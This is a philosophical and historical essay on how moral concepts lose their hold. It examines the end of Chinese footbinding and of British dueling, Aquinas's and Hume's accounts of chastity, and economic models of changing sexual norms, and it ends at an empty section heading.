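Families most often said they bound their daughters' feet to secure them a good marriage. Bound feet also showed that a family had rank and kept a woman close to home, which was supposed to guarantee her chastity and so her family's honor. People knew how much binding hurt. Haidt (2010), in *In the Eyes of Others*, quotes a poet who found bound feet erotic but could not bear to hear a girl's cries at her first binding. The Manchu emperors tried to abolish the custom in 1665, with frightening penalties, and failed. Chinese scholars who condemned it in the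 early nineteenth century also failed to end it.

Missionaries founded the first anti-footbinding society in 1874 for their converts. Its members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In April 1895 Mrs. Archibald Little, the wife of a British merchant, started the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai for Chinese outside the churches. Two years later Chinese reformers set up the Anti-Footbinding Society in the same city, and it eventually had 300,000 members.

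Kang Youwei, an official and reformer, had refused to bind his daughters' feet. In 1898, three years after Japan defeated China in war, he asked the emperor to ban the practice. He argued that Europeans and Americans were strong because their mothers did not have bound feet, and that China needed strong children to compete with other nations. He added that footbinding, more than anything else, made the Chinese "objects of ridicule". The emperor issued a ban, which the court soon withdrew. An edict of 1902 urged people to give up the custom, and the new republic banned it in 1912.

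The most famous evidence of how quickly footbinding ended comes from the sociologist Sidney Gamble's survey of Tinghsien, a rural district about 125 miles south of Beijing. In an article quoted in Big Think's *How to Change Society*, Appiah says that 99 percent of the women born before 1890 had bound feet, and none of those born after 1919 did. Mackie reports Gamble's figures as the share of the population with bound feet, falling from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919. But those years must be years of birth, because the women who had bound feet in 1889 had not all died or recovered by 1919.

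The correction changes the dates of the decline by several years. A girl born in 1899 would have had her feet bound around 1905, so 94 percent of mothers in Tinghsien were still binding their daughters' feet after the first societies, Kang's petition and the edict of 1902. They gave up the practice over the next twenty years or so. Elsewhere it lasted longer. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analyzed interviews with several thousand women from inland, mostly rural places. Of the women born before 1943, most of whom were born after 1905, 57 percent had bound feet at some time, if only briefly.

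### National shame and the marriage market

Appiah attributes the end of footbinding to a change in the honor world of China's educated elite. While they thought of China as the center of civilization, they didn't care about foreign opinion. After a series of military defeats they began to measure China against other nations, and they found that foreigners were passing around photographs of bound feet. Footbinding, which had brought honor to families, now brought shame on the country. High-ranking families gave it up, and families below them followed.

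The claim that the arguments against the practice were old is weaker for footbinding than for dueling. The New York Review of Books reviewer objects that Kang's points about weak children and competition between nations were new and important. They were also arguments about consequences, which a reader could accept without feeling shame. Foreigners despised footbinding partly for its cruelty, so the ridicule that Kang complained of had a moral basis. Moral criticism from abroad may have influenced Chinese officials through their sense of honor when the same criticism from their own scholars had not.

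Mackie, a political scientist, instead explains footbinding as a convention, a practice that each person follows because everyone else does, as drivers keep to one side of the road. Parents might all prefer that nobody bound feet, but a family that stopped alone would have an unmarriageable daughter. He thinks the custom began as a way for emperors to control the many women they kept, and that families competing to marry upward copied and exaggerated it. The convention then kept the practice going long after those origins stopped mattering.

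An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose that 101 families marry among themselves. Each family either binds its daughters' feet or leaves them natural, and gets a score for how well it does. Binding scores 0 when everybody else binds. As other families stop, the score for binding rises a little because bound daughters become rarer, but the score for natural feet rises much faster because more families will accept an unbound daughter.

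| Other families with natural feet | Binding, before the campaign | Natural feet, before the campaign | Binding, after the campaign | Natural feet, after the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −4 | −14 |
| 10 | 2 | −10 | −2 | −4 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 16 | 86 |

Before the campaign, a family that stops binding alone drops from 0 to −20, so no family stops, although each would score 80 if all of them did. Suppose 21 families promise one another to leave their daughters' feet natural. Each scores 0, as before, and each new member raises the others' scores. Families outside the association still prefer binding, which gives them about 4. The association then spends some years teaching people that binding is worse, and natural feet better, than they had thought, which changes the scores to those in the last two columns. Outsiders now do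 better with natural feet, and every family that switches makes switching more attractive to the others. Soon the whole marriage market has switched.

Mackie says the temptation to break the pledge disappears once the association is large enough that its members are no worse off, but in the example the temptation remains. Before the campaign has changed anyone's mind, a pledged family would score 4 by binding its daughter's feet and 0 by keeping its word. The second part of the pledge helps, since the sons of other members would refuse to marry the girl. Mackie also notes that breaking a public promise would damage a family's honor, so honor plays a part in his explanation too, though a smaller one than in Appiah's.

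The convention model explains why people who disliked footbinding practiced it, why bans failed, and why the practice ended quickly in places where that had seemed impossible. These facts are harder to explain with the other accounts. Mackie wanted to apply the model to infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting, and found the same pattern there. In a 1980 survey of Somali students, 60 percent of the women thought that genital cutting should end, but 66 percent planned it for their daughters. The model also gives a precise meaning to Appiah's remark that the reformers needed organizations as well as arguments.

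In Mackie's model, parents bound their daughters' feet because they thought it necessary for marriage, and stopped when they no longer thought so. The village evidence doesn't fit this well. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) used data on 7,314 rural women and found that two-thirds did not marry into better-off families and 22 percent married into poorer ones. According to Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, binding made no significant difference to most women's marriages in the early twentieth century. Mackie could answer that the belief sustained the custom even if it was false. But Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips also report that women still believed bound feet brought a better marriage after the custom had ended, whereas in Mackie's model the custom ends when that expectation changes.

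### Girls' work and factory yarn

Bossen and Gates think binding made young girls sit still and work with their hands, a use most writers had overlooked. Lovely Flower's mother talked about marriage but put her to spinning at once, and the girl later spun for other people in return for money or steamed bread. When cheap factory yarn and cloth reached a district, this work lost its value, and so did binding. Melissa Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that a new road or railroad, rather than social pressure, ended footbinding in the countryside.

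This explains why footbinding ended at different times in neighboring districts, as roads and railroads reached them. It also explains why most of the village women Gates interviewed had never heard anti-footbinding propaganda. Bossen and Gates found that the odds of having bound feet were about 2.1 times higher for girls who did handwork for income. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips used largely the same interviews but also accounted for wealth, schooling and other factors, and found that girls who did commercial handwork were only 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet, and only 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan province.

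Part of that gap may come from the difference between odds and likelihoods. If 80 percent of the girls who did no paid handwork had bound feet, their odds were 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.1 raises the share to about 89 percent, only 1.1 times as high. Either way, the effect looks modest where nearly everyone bound feet, and handwork cannot be the only thing that kept the custom going. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that whether a girl's mother had bound feet was a better predictor of footbinding than whether the girl did commercial handwork. They also found that, among girls who spun, those with bound feet did not spin more cotton per day than the rest, which is a little surprising if mothers bound feet to get more work done.

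The bans also made no detectable difference in these interviews. Women who remembered hearing about a ban as girls were as likely to have bound feet as women who did not. This is a weak test, because parents made the decision and may have known about bans that their daughters had not heard of. Evidence from Taiwan suggests that a determined government could do a great deal to end footbinding. The Japanese colonial government banned the practice there in 1915 and used local officials to enforce the ban. According to *What led to the demise of foot binding*, the share of adult women in Taiwan with bound feet fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920. Many grown women must have taken off their bindings, since sparing young girls could not have lowered the adult share so quickly.

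The explanations may apply to different people. The honor explanation seems most plausible for officials and wealthy city families, who read Kang and cared what foreigners thought. The pledge societies also recruited mainly in cities and among converts. In the villages, where most Chinese people lived, cheaper yarn probably mattered more. Mackie himself thinks the labor evidence complements his model, and that village families may have felt the societies' influence indirectly, by copying richer people. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) also found that both marriage and work mattered, though it studied how footbinding arose rather than how it ended. Marriage competition encouraged the practice, and a higher cost of women's labor discouraged it.

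### Whether honor ended with the practices

The end of a practice is weak evidence that a concept has ended. A mother who stopped binding her daughter's feet because nobody would buy homespun thread any more might still have thought that bound feet were more respectable and that a daughter's chastity was a matter of family honor. To the extent that the labor explanation is true, footbinding could have ended without any change in people's concept of honor.

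If Appiah's explanation is true, honor must have survived the end of these practices. Kang could hope to shame the emperor and his officials only if they cared about honor, and the Englishmen who told Wellington that dueling was beneath him could hope to shame him only if he did too. Appeals to shame would have failed with disengaged users of the concept. So on Appiah's account, a new judgment about what was honorable replaced an old one, and each motivated the people who made it.

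Earlier versions of the Articles of War protected officers who refused a challenge, on the ground that they were obeying orders. The 1844 version declared that it suited the character of honorable men to apologize for an insult and to accept an apology when they received one. The army had previously appealed only to officers' duty to obey, but now it told them that they could keep their honor without fighting.

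Some officers did not accept this. In 1862 a court-martial revealed that a colonel had tried to bully a Captain Robertson out of his regiment for not fighting a duel. In February that year an Irish member of Parliament named O'Donaghue sent a challenge to Sir Robert Peel, son of the former prime minister, who had called some Irish politicians "manikin traitors". The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, heard of it and made sure that Peel did not accept. Masterson found that newspapers were divided. Several London weeklies thought Peel was more to blame, because he had used language that a gentleman could not be expected to ignore. By then there had been almost no duels in England for ten years. People still thought that an insult to a man's honor called for an answer, but they no longer agreed on what it should be.

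Honor in Appiah's sense, a right to respect under some code, therefore survived both changes. But its survival was almost certain under his definition, because nearly every society has some code that settles who deserves respect. The concept of a gentleman's honor was much more specific. It determined whom he had to treat as an equal and which words he could not forgive, and it required him to be ready to die rather than let them pass. In Britain this concept had lost its most important demand by about 1850. It is harder to say whether what remained was the same concept with milder demands or a new one under the old name. People already found the word's meaning unstable while duels were still common. Kantor, in *Honor, Romanticism, and the Hidden Value of Modernity*, quotes a comic poem of 1815 called "The Duel", in which the meaning of honor "seems to change in ev'ry street".

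There is some reason to think that the gentleman's version of honor eventually disappeared too. George Eliot's *Middlemarch* (1871–72) describes the cold scholar Casaubon as resolved to be "a man of honor according to the code", and the phrase is meant critically. The psychologist Haidt argues that peer honor needs an honor world whose members watch one another closely, and that large, mobile societies break up such worlds (dignity may have taken over some of honor's role). His example is the University of Virginia, where students have run an honor system since 1842. In its early days, a few hundred planters' sons expelled anyone who behaved dishonorably, because they felt that he disgraced them all. Expulsion was still the only penalty in 2010, when the university had 21,000 students, but students who learned that a classmate had cheated usually did nothing. They thought cheating was unfair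 to others, but they didn't feel dishonored by it, and expulsion seemed too harsh.

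## What chastity meant and how it lost its hold

The duelists' code allowed gentlemen, but not ladies, to take lovers. This double standard may have been part of the concept of chastity, or it may only show how badly men lived up to it. The accounts of chastity given by the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and the Scottish philosopher David Hume imply opposite answers. They also suggest different explanations of how the concept lost its hold, because a change that removed the point of chastity as Hume understood it could leave Aquinas's version unaffected.

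### Aquinas on reason and desire

Aquinas discussed chastity around 1270 in a chapter of his *Summa Theologiae*, available in English as the Thomistic Institute's *Of Chastity*. He connects the word with "chastise" because reason chastises sexual desire, which needs curbing as a child does. Chastity is part of temperance, the virtue of moderating bodily pleasures, and concerns sex as abstinence concerns food. He thinks sexual desire needs its own virtue because it overpowers reason more than hunger does and grows stronger when people give in to it.

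Aquinas places chastity in the soul, because it consists in using the body as one's reason judges and one's will chooses. This is his reply to the objection that chastity belongs to the body, since people call someone chaste for what she does with certain parts of it. He also answers the objection that chastity cannot be a virtue because a man can take it from a woman by force. Quoting Augustine, he says that another person's violence cannot take away the holiness of a woman whose mind holds to its purpose. So a family that thinks a rapist has destroyed its daughter's chastity is not using Aquinas's concept.

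On this account, a wife who stays faithful only because she fears discovery lacks the virtue of chastity. A couple who enjoy sex with each other can both be chaste, since Aquinas says in *Question 153* that even great pleasure is not a fault in a sexual act guided by reason. Husbands need the virtue as much as wives do. Aquinas quotes a sermon in which Augustine scolds men who want their wives to resist lust but give in to it at once themselves.

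The idea that reason should govern desire doesn't by itself rule out sex outside marriage. Aquinas argues against such sex elsewhere in the *Summa*, on the grounds that a child needs a father as well as a mother to bring it up and that men naturally want to be certain which children are theirs. He holds that a man who sleeps with an unmarried woman and then provides for their child still does wrong, because the law is based on what usually happens, not on particular cases. This part of his argument is close to Hume's.

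### Hume on fathers and gossip

Hume discussed chastity in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he argued that some virtues, such as justice, exist only because people have adopted conventions that serve their common interests. He thought it obvious that women's modesty had no foundation in nature, and wanted to show how education and interest could produce it. *Good Men's Women* (1979) calls chastity something of a test case for Hume's account of what is natural and what is artificial in morality.

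Hume's argument begins with children, who are helpless for years and need two parents to support them. A man will accept the work and expense only if he believes the children are his, and he can be mistaken about this in a way their mother cannot. From this "trivial and anatomical observation", Hume derives the great difference between the duties of men and women.

Husbands therefore need some assurance that their wives are faithful. The law cannot give it, because adultery is hard to prove, but gossip can, because people will ruin a woman's reputation on suspicions that no court would accept. So a society that wants fathers to support their children has to attach more shame to a wife's infidelity than its injustice alone would bring, and praise her chastity in proportion.

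But Hume thinks shame would not be enough, because a tempted woman compares a present pleasure with a distant disgrace and can usually persuade herself that nobody will find out. Girls must therefore learn to dread whatever might lead to sex, including certain ways of talking and holding themselves, before any temptation arises, and Hume explains modesty as this learned dread.

Hume presents these steps as the reasoning of an imaginary philosopher. He adds that a philosopher who did not know human nature well would think the scheme hopeless, because it requires people to condemn infidelity more than other injustices, although the strength of the temptation makes it easier to excuse. (Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, reads Hume as calling the scheme a fantasy, which reverses his point.) In practice, nobody had to design it. Men with an interest in women's fidelity disapproved of infidelity,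 people with no such interest were "carried along with the stream", and parents taught the rule to girls too young to question it.

The rule then spread beyond its purpose. A widow of sixty who takes a lover cannot deceive any man about a child, but her neighbors judge her as harshly as they would her daughter. Hume explains this by our habit of extending a general rule to similar cases unless an obvious difference stops us. Men and women differ obviously, so people saw that the reason for the rule did not apply to men and never held men to it as strictly. The difference between women who can have children and women who no longer can is less obvious, so the rule covers women "from their earliest infancy to their extremest old-age".

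Hume thinks men also have a duty of chastity, but a weaker one than women's, because society has less interest in it and an obligation weakens along with the interest that supports it. He compares it to a prince's duty to keep treaties. People forgive a prince who breaks his word more readily than a private person who does, because nations need one another's cooperation less than individuals do. As proof that male chastity matters less, he appeals to the practice and feelings of "all nations and ages".

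This is an overstatement, since Christian teachers had held husbands and wives to the same standard for centuries, even if few husbands met it. Hume's argument also explains the fidelity of wives better than the virginity of unmarried girls. If a girl takes a lover at eighteen and marries at twenty-five, the affair need not cast doubt on who fathered the children of her marriage. Hume could say that the rule spread to unmarried girls as it did to widows, or that suitors take a girl's past as a sign of how she will behave after the wedding. His account still explains the double standard much better than Aquinas's, which makes the double standard look like a failure to apply the concept of chastity.

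### One standard for both sexes

Mary Wollstonecraft attacked the double standard in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), but not chastity itself. She thought that women naturally have the same appetites as men and that everyone has a duty to control them. She complained that women learned to protect their reputation instead of their chastity. A married woman of high rank could have affairs and keep her place in society, while an unmarried girl who gave in once to a man she loved was disgraced forever. Wollstonecraft thought the wife had done worse, because she had broken a solemn promise.

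Hume had described much the same system of gossip without complaint. Both he and Wollstonecraft think it works through women's fear for their reputation. For Hume, that fear is sufficient if it keeps women faithful enough to reassure fathers. Wollstonecraft, whose view is closer to Aquinas's, thinks a woman who fears only for her reputation isn't chaste at all.

Wollstonecraft wanted to end the double standard by making men as chaste as women were supposed to be. What happened was closer to the opposite, as women gained the freedom that men already had. In *Contraception and Chastity*, the Catholic philosopher Anscombe (1972) wrote that Christian morality had held men to the standard of chastity that pagans set for respectable women, while the new morality held women only to the standard that pagans set for men. She blamed contraception for the change.

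Anscombe thought the traditional objection to sex outside marriage was that sex is right only in an arrangement that typically gives children a mother and a father. If contraception is innocent and people use it reliably whenever they should not have children, she wrote, it becomes very difficult to see what is wrong with sex outside marriage. She therefore had to show that contraception is wrong in itself. She argued that a couple who use it change the kind of act they perform, because they deliberately make a potentially fertile act infertile. A couple who have sex only on infertile days may also aim to avoid conceiving, but each time they perform an ordinary act of intercourse. She compared contraception to forging a check for a good cause, which is still forgery.

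Several philosophers found this distinction unconvincing. Peter Winch objected that restricting sex to infertile days is also a method, and changes the character of each act as much as a pill does. Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner pointed out that both couples deliberately have intercourse when the woman is infertile. They asked what Anscombe would say about a natural herb or spring water that was part of a normal diet and made women infertile while they took it. They thought it absurd for a great moral question to depend on how to classify the herb, and concluded that she should give up the prohibition on contraception.

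Their objections seem right, but they mostly do not address Anscombe's other defense of chastity. She distinguished virtues that matter only because they make life run well, such as honesty about property, from virtues that are useful but whose value does not come from their usefulness. Her example of the second kind is respect for life. Everyone's life is more pleasant if people do not murder one another, but this would be a comic explanation of why murder is wrong, since the main person wronged is the victim. She thought chastity was also a virtue of the second kind. In her view, sex is never casual in the way that picking and eating a mushroom on a walk can be, and people who treat it casually dishonor their bodies. She compared recognizing this to the ordinary feeling that a corpse should not be put out with the garbage.

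Nearly everybody shares the feeling about corpses, but many people sincerely report that casual sex has done them no harm or dishonor. Anscombe replied that everyone sometimes reveals a similar feeling about sex, through shame, disgust or dirty jokes. But people also joke about digestion, and they can be ashamed of something because their parents taught them to be, as Hume would have expected.

Other modern Catholics defend chastity while relying less on Anscombe's argument about kinds of act. Karol Wojtyła, the Polish philosopher who became Pope John Paul II, argued in *Love and Responsibility* (1960) that one must never treat a person merely as a means to pleasure. He understood chastity as the ability to see and value the whole person, rather than only a body to desire. The Catholic Catechism defines it as the successful integration of sexuality within the person, and asks it of everyone,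 including married couples. These versions owe much more to Aquinas than to Hume. They do not mention assuring fathers of paternity, and they give husbands and wives the same reasons to be chaste. Wojtyła agreed with Anscombe that contraception had damaged sexual morality. Kampowski (2020), in *Chastity and Respect for Human Life*, discusses his later claim, as pope, that contraception and abortion are "fruits of the same tree".

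### The fall in stigma

Anscombe admitted that people had never generally lived by the Christian standard of chastity. A rise in sex outside marriage is therefore weak evidence that the concept lost its hold. Better evidence comes from how people treated those who broke the rule.

Earlier communities punished sex outside marriage harshly. In *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014) describe a Lancashire couple who had a child outside marriage. In 1601 magistrates ordered them whipped and then put in the stocks, naked from the waist up, under a sign announcing their offense. In New Haven between 1710 and 1750, 69 percent of all criminal cases concerned premarital sex. Money was part of the motive. An English statute of 1610 sent unmarried mothers to a house of correction for a year, but only if the parish might have to support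 the child. Taxpayers therefore had a financial interest in chastity, which neither Aquinas nor Hume discusses.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues collected estimates of how many American women had sex before marriage during the twentieth century and how many approved of it. They counted a woman as approving if she told pollsters that premarital sex was not wrong, or wrong only sometimes. They also estimated the yearly chance that a sexually active girl would become pregnant, averaged over those who used contraception and those who did not.

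| Year | Women who had premarital sex by age 19 | Women who approved of premarital sex | Yearly chance of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 6% | no figure | 72% |
| 1968 | about 40% | 15% | 54% |
| 1983 | 73% | 45% | 37% |
| 2002 | 75% | no figure | 28% |

Practice changed well before opinion did. Approval of premarital sex tripled between 1968 and 1983, when most 19-year-olds were already having it and most women said it was wrong. Some women may have disapproved only because they worried about teenage pregnancy. The polls also don't cover adultery, which most Americans still condemn.

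The economists' explanation is that sex became safer. In their model, a girl has premarital sex if her enjoyment of it is greater than *p* × (*C* + *S* − *F*). *p* is the chance that she becomes pregnant during her teens, *C* is the damage a baby would do to her earnings and marriage prospects, *S* is the shame she would feel about the birth, and *F* is how much this shame shrinks when other girls are having sex too. Parents decide how much shame to instill. Instilling it takes time and effort, so they do less of it when the risk of pregnancy falls.

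Suppose *C* + *S* − *F* is 10 for some girl. The researchers estimate that a sexually active girl's chance of becoming pregnant during her teens fell from 45 percent in 1900 to 20 percent around 2000. So in 1900 she would have had sex only if she valued it at more than 4.5, but by 2000 a value above 2 was enough, even if her parents taught her the same lessons.

In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model, the share of girls having premarital sex rises from 26 percent in 1900 to 64 percent around 2000. They chose the model's settings to fit modern data, so the match around 2000 is weak evidence for the model. The year 1900 is a better test, and there the model's figure is more than four times the 6 percent in the data. Adding a church and a state that make parents feel disgraced by a daughter's illegitimate child lowers the model's figure for 1900 to 17 percent, which is still almost three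 times the figure in the data. Either something besides the risk of pregnancy kept girls chaste in 1900, or many women concealed what they had done.

In the model, 82 percent of girls would have had premarital sex even in 1900 if parents had taught no shame at all. If parents had kept teaching as much shame as they did in 1900, the share would still have risen from 26 to 53 percent by 2000. So most of the rise in the model comes directly from the lower risk, and the decline in shame accounts for the remaining eleven points.

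Teenagers' risk of pregnancy fell mainly because existing contraceptive methods improved and the share of girls using one rose from 40 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 2002. The pill, which often gets the credit for the sexual revolution, hardly mattered for teenagers because few of them used it.

The shame in this model is only a small part of what chastity involved. A girl in the model feels it if she has a baby outside marriage, but not if she has sex and avoids pregnancy. The girls Hume described learned to dread even what leads up to sex, and Aquinas placed the fault in the act itself, whatever its consequences. The model also has no separate measure of approval. The researchers assume that each generation approves of premarital sex to the extent that it had it, so the model cannot represent a woman who had sex before marriage and felt guilty for years. Parents in the model teach about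 as much shame in 1980 as in 1900, although actual approval of premarital sex was rising quickly in the 1970s.

Survey evidence shows that shame still affected teenagers' sexual behavior in the 1990s. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used interviews with the same American teenagers in 1994 and 1996. Among girls who had not had sex by 1994, those who felt less shame were more likely to have had it by 1996. A typical difference in shame changed the likelihood by about five percentage points. Their measure of shame combines religious belief with worries about pregnancy and a mother's disapproval, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from valuing chastity.

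### Giving up, losing hold or drifting away

Williams left open whether people had given up chastity, lost hold of it or drifted away from it. If they had only drifted, most older women would have kept their opinions, and younger women who had learned the rule less thoroughly would gradually have replaced them. The model works this way because its measure of approval changes only as one generation replaces another.

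Simple arithmetic suggests that this cannot explain the whole rise. Women who reached adulthood between 1968 and 1983 made up roughly a third of adult American women by 1983. If all of them had approved of premarital sex, and approval among older women had stayed at 15 percent, total approval would have reached about 43 percent, slightly less than the 45 percent that pollsters found. Many of the younger women surely disapproved, so a good number of older women must have changed their minds. Differences between polls may explain part of the rise, though probably not most of it.

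Some people may have given up the concept for reasons they could state, such as its unfairness to women. Institutions did this too. In 1971 the German Protestant Church issued a memorandum which implied that couples who intended to marry could decide for themselves whether to have sex first. In 1987 the Episcopal bishop of Newark called on his church to recognize and bless relationships outside marriage. In both countries, many unmarried couples were already having sex. Other people probably drifted away from the concept. A mother who had condemned premarital sex all her life might find in 1975 that she could not think of her own unmarried daughter as ruined, without having decided that the rule was wrong. The polls cannot distinguish her from a woman who had changed her mind because of an argument. Drifting away fits the later decades best, when many girls grew up with little of the concept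 to give up.

Contraception explains fairly well why Hume's version of chastity lost its hold. Queloz distinguishes the reasons a concept gives people from their reasons for using the concept at all, which he calls "reasons for reasons". For Hume, people had the concept of chastity because fathers needed assurance that their children were their own, and contraception made it less likely that a wife's lover would father a child. If an obligation weakens with the interest behind it, the stigma should have weakened too. Hume also observed that people keep applying a general rule after its purpose has gone, which explains why the stigma weakened late and why women's disapproval of premarital sex outlasted much of the risk of pregnancy.

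Other changes besides contraception weakened this interest. As more women earned wages and governments did more to support poor mothers, children depended less on a father's willingness to provide. Genetic paternity tests would have given Hume's husbands the assurance they wanted, but the tests became available only in the later 1980s, after approval of premarital sex had tripled, so they cannot have caused that increase.

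The decline of Aquinas's concept of chastity is harder to explain by contraception. Contraception weakens his argument against sex outside marriage, because sex now usually doesn't produce a child who needs a father, but it doesn't affect his claim that reason should govern desire. Many people who reject the rule about marriage still believe something like that claim when they criticize a man for pursuing his friend's wife or pressing a reluctant girlfriend, though they would call him selfish rather than unchaste. To give up Aquinas's concept, people also had to stop believing that sex has a purpose they ought to respect. Contraception may have encouraged this by letting them separate sex from children, but the decline of religious belief may have done so too.

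Aquinas's version may never have had much influence on most people. If it had, they would have condemned unfaithful husbands as severely as unfaithful wives, but they seldom did. Parents could teach a daughter that chastity pleased God while mainly fearing that she would get pregnant. Once that fear faded, they had only the religious reason left to persuade her.

Some people, most obviously devout Catholics, still regard chastity as a virtue. The philosopher Michael Dummett, himself a Catholic, complained in Commonweal that Williams had announced "with satisfaction" that nobody now does. But even serious religious belief was only moderately related to sexual behavior among American teenagers in 1994. According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, 36.5 percent of girls who said religion was very important to them had already had sex, compared with 47.2 percent of those who called it fairly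 unimportant.

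## When a moral concept counts as refuted

The polls on premarital sex show that many Americans stopped condemning it, but not that they learned they had been wrong to condemn it. Chastity counts as refuted only if people gave it up because they found a mistake in it. Such a mistake is hard to find because the concept of chastity, unlike the claim "She is chaste," cannot be true or false.

To refute a concept, one therefore has to find a claim that its users cannot avoid making and show that the claim is false. *Debunking Concepts* (Queloz 2023) describes two ways to do this. One is to show that the concept refers to nothing, as happened with phlogiston. The other is to show that the concept applies to real things but presupposes something false about them. The philosopher Matti Eklund gives the example of "slutty". He thinks some behavior fits the word, but that people who use it presuppose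 a false claim about value, presumably that a woman who behaves this way deserves contempt.

A sentence can presuppose something without asserting it. "Ann has stopped smoking" and "Ann hasn't stopped smoking" both presuppose that Ann used to smoke, so if she never did, the denial is as misleading as the assertion. Likewise, someone who thinks that "chaste" presupposes a falsehood will not want to call a woman unchaste either. (Philosophers dispute whether a false presupposition leaves a sentence neither true nor false.)

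People who use a thick concept in the engaged way may rely on factual beliefs, on evaluative beliefs, and on the claim that the facts support the evaluation. Someone who calls a man cruel to his dog assumes that dogs can suffer, that their suffering matters, and that indifference to it reflects badly on the man. If any of these were false, nobody could sensibly go on calling people cruel to dogs. But people could give up many of their other beliefs about a concept and still use it as before, so refuting one of those beliefs does not refute the concept.

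### "He was bound in honor to fight"

The factual beliefs behind this sentence were mostly true. A code existed, and gentlemen did despise a man who ignored it. To refute this, a critic would have had to show that men who refused challenges kept the respect of their equals, but the bullying of Captain Robertson suggests that they did not. Medieval trial by combat depended on the doubtful belief that God would give victory to the man in the right, but gentlemen in 1800 did not suppose that the better shot must be telling the truth.

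The sentence also assumes that a gentleman's standing was worth risking his life for. Critics of dueling denied this, and many duelists agreed that dueling was wrong. But the sentence is about what honor required, so an argument that dueling is immoral shows at most that the man should not have fought. To refute the sentence, a critic would have to show that honor gave him no reason to fight, not even one that morality outweighed. Nobody seems to have shown this, and it would be hard to do, since most people still think it matters whether they deserve others' respect.

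The weakest point in the code was the claim that a man who let an insult pass deserved contempt. Gentlemen took a refusal to fight as a sign of cowardice, but it was poor evidence of it. A devout officer who refused and endured his regiment's mockery was arguably braver than one who fought because he dreaded that mockery. A defender of the code could answer that refusing was dishonorable in itself, whatever it revealed about the man, just as a lie is dishonest even if the liar means well. Evidence about courage would then be irrelevant, and the critic would have to argue that the rule had no point.

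### "She is chaste"

Some factual beliefs about chastity are false. People long believed that a midwife or doctor could tell whether a woman was a virgin by examining her, but no examination can do this. That belief was about how to find out who was chaste, so its being false does not refute the concept.

Hume's belief that husbands could not be sure which children were theirs was true in 1740. It is much less true now, so one reason for valuing chastity has lapsed. A parent who relied on that reason today might be making a mistake, but nobody has discovered that Hume's contemporaries were wrong to believe it.

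Many people also believed that God commands chastity. To refute this belief, one would have to show that there is no God or that God gave no such command. Many have stopped believing in the command, but no argument against it has convinced most believers. Aquinas also defended chastity with arguments about reason and the needs of children, which do not depend on a command.

Critics did better against the belief that a woman's restraint matters more than a man's. They had to show that no difference between the sexes justified the different standards. Hume offered such a difference, but even on his account the rule also covered widows of sixty, to whom his justification did not apply. This comes close to refuting a concept of chastity, but only one that includes the double standard, and Aquinas's does not.

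The remaining claim, which Aquinas's concept requires, is that sexual restraint reflects well on a person. Critics could attack it by showing that people who ignore it are no worse for doing so, but Anscombe thought that casual sex dishonored people whether they noticed or not. It is unclear what evidence could show that she was wrong, so she and her critics simply disagree about this claim.

### Did the demands ever bind anyone?

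A moral realist may think all this misses a simpler discovery, that the demands never bound anyone. On this view, no gentleman ever had a duty of honor to fight, although thousands believed they did, and an unmarried girl in 1750 who thought she had disgraced herself by taking a lover was mistaken.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell (2018) use the term "proper de-moralization" for cases where people rightly come to see conduct they once thought impermissible as morally neutral or even good. Their examples include lending money at interest, interracial marriage, refusing to die for king and country, and premarital sex. They call the abandoned rules "surplus moral constraints" because the rules limited people's freedom without a valid reason. They also include the code of honor, since a man who believes that every insult calls for violence may risk his life against his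 own deeper values. In this case, people came to see walking away from an insult as permissible.

Buchanan and Powell take these examples for granted, without arguing for each one, because they assume a broadly liberal outlook. On that outlook, a rule must serve people's freedom and welfare, and an appeal to religious authority or tradition is not enough to justify it. Anscombe would have rejected that outlook, so their list could not have persuaded her that chastity was a mistake.

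They also admit that people sometimes drop a rule they ought to have kept. Under the Nazis, many ordinary Germans came to think it permissible to treat Jews in ways they had thought wrong before. A change of mind is therefore not evidence of a discovery, and one has to ask whether the old rule was justified.

It can be difficult to judge whether a moral demand is a surplus constraint. Buchanan and Powell discuss the stigma on unmarried mothers, which plainly hurts the women who suffer it. In a society that gives such mothers no support, and where many poor women have little chance of a good marriage, the stigma might still do women as a whole more good than harm in the long run. If so, it would not be a surplus constraint there, though it might become one if the government started to support single mothers. This possibility casts doubt on the claim that the demand never bound anyone, since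 it may have bound some people until their circumstances changed.

Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, thinks instead that people improve their moral beliefs by deepening their grasp of concepts they already have, and that ignorance of new moral ideas does not explain past moral failures. Her view fits the British army's declaration of 1844 that honorable men apologize for their insults. Officers who accepted it could say that they now understood honor better, in which case they had rejected one conception of honor but kept the concept. Her view fits chastity less well. Wollstonecraft wanted people to understand chastity better and apply it to men, but most people eventually stopped living by it. Moody-Adams would have to say that they came to understand some other concept better, such as equality.

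The philosopher Matthew Congdon doubts that the right concepts were available all along. In a Syndicate symposium on his book *Moral Articulation*, he and his critics discuss his view that new moral concepts, such as sexual harassment, partly create the ways of living that people then use them to judge. He allows that the humiliation and suffering harassment caused existed before anyone had a name for them. So he could agree that critics of the old sexual morality were responding to something real, but deny that they had uncovered a standard that had always existed.

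### Arguments that people ignored for centuries

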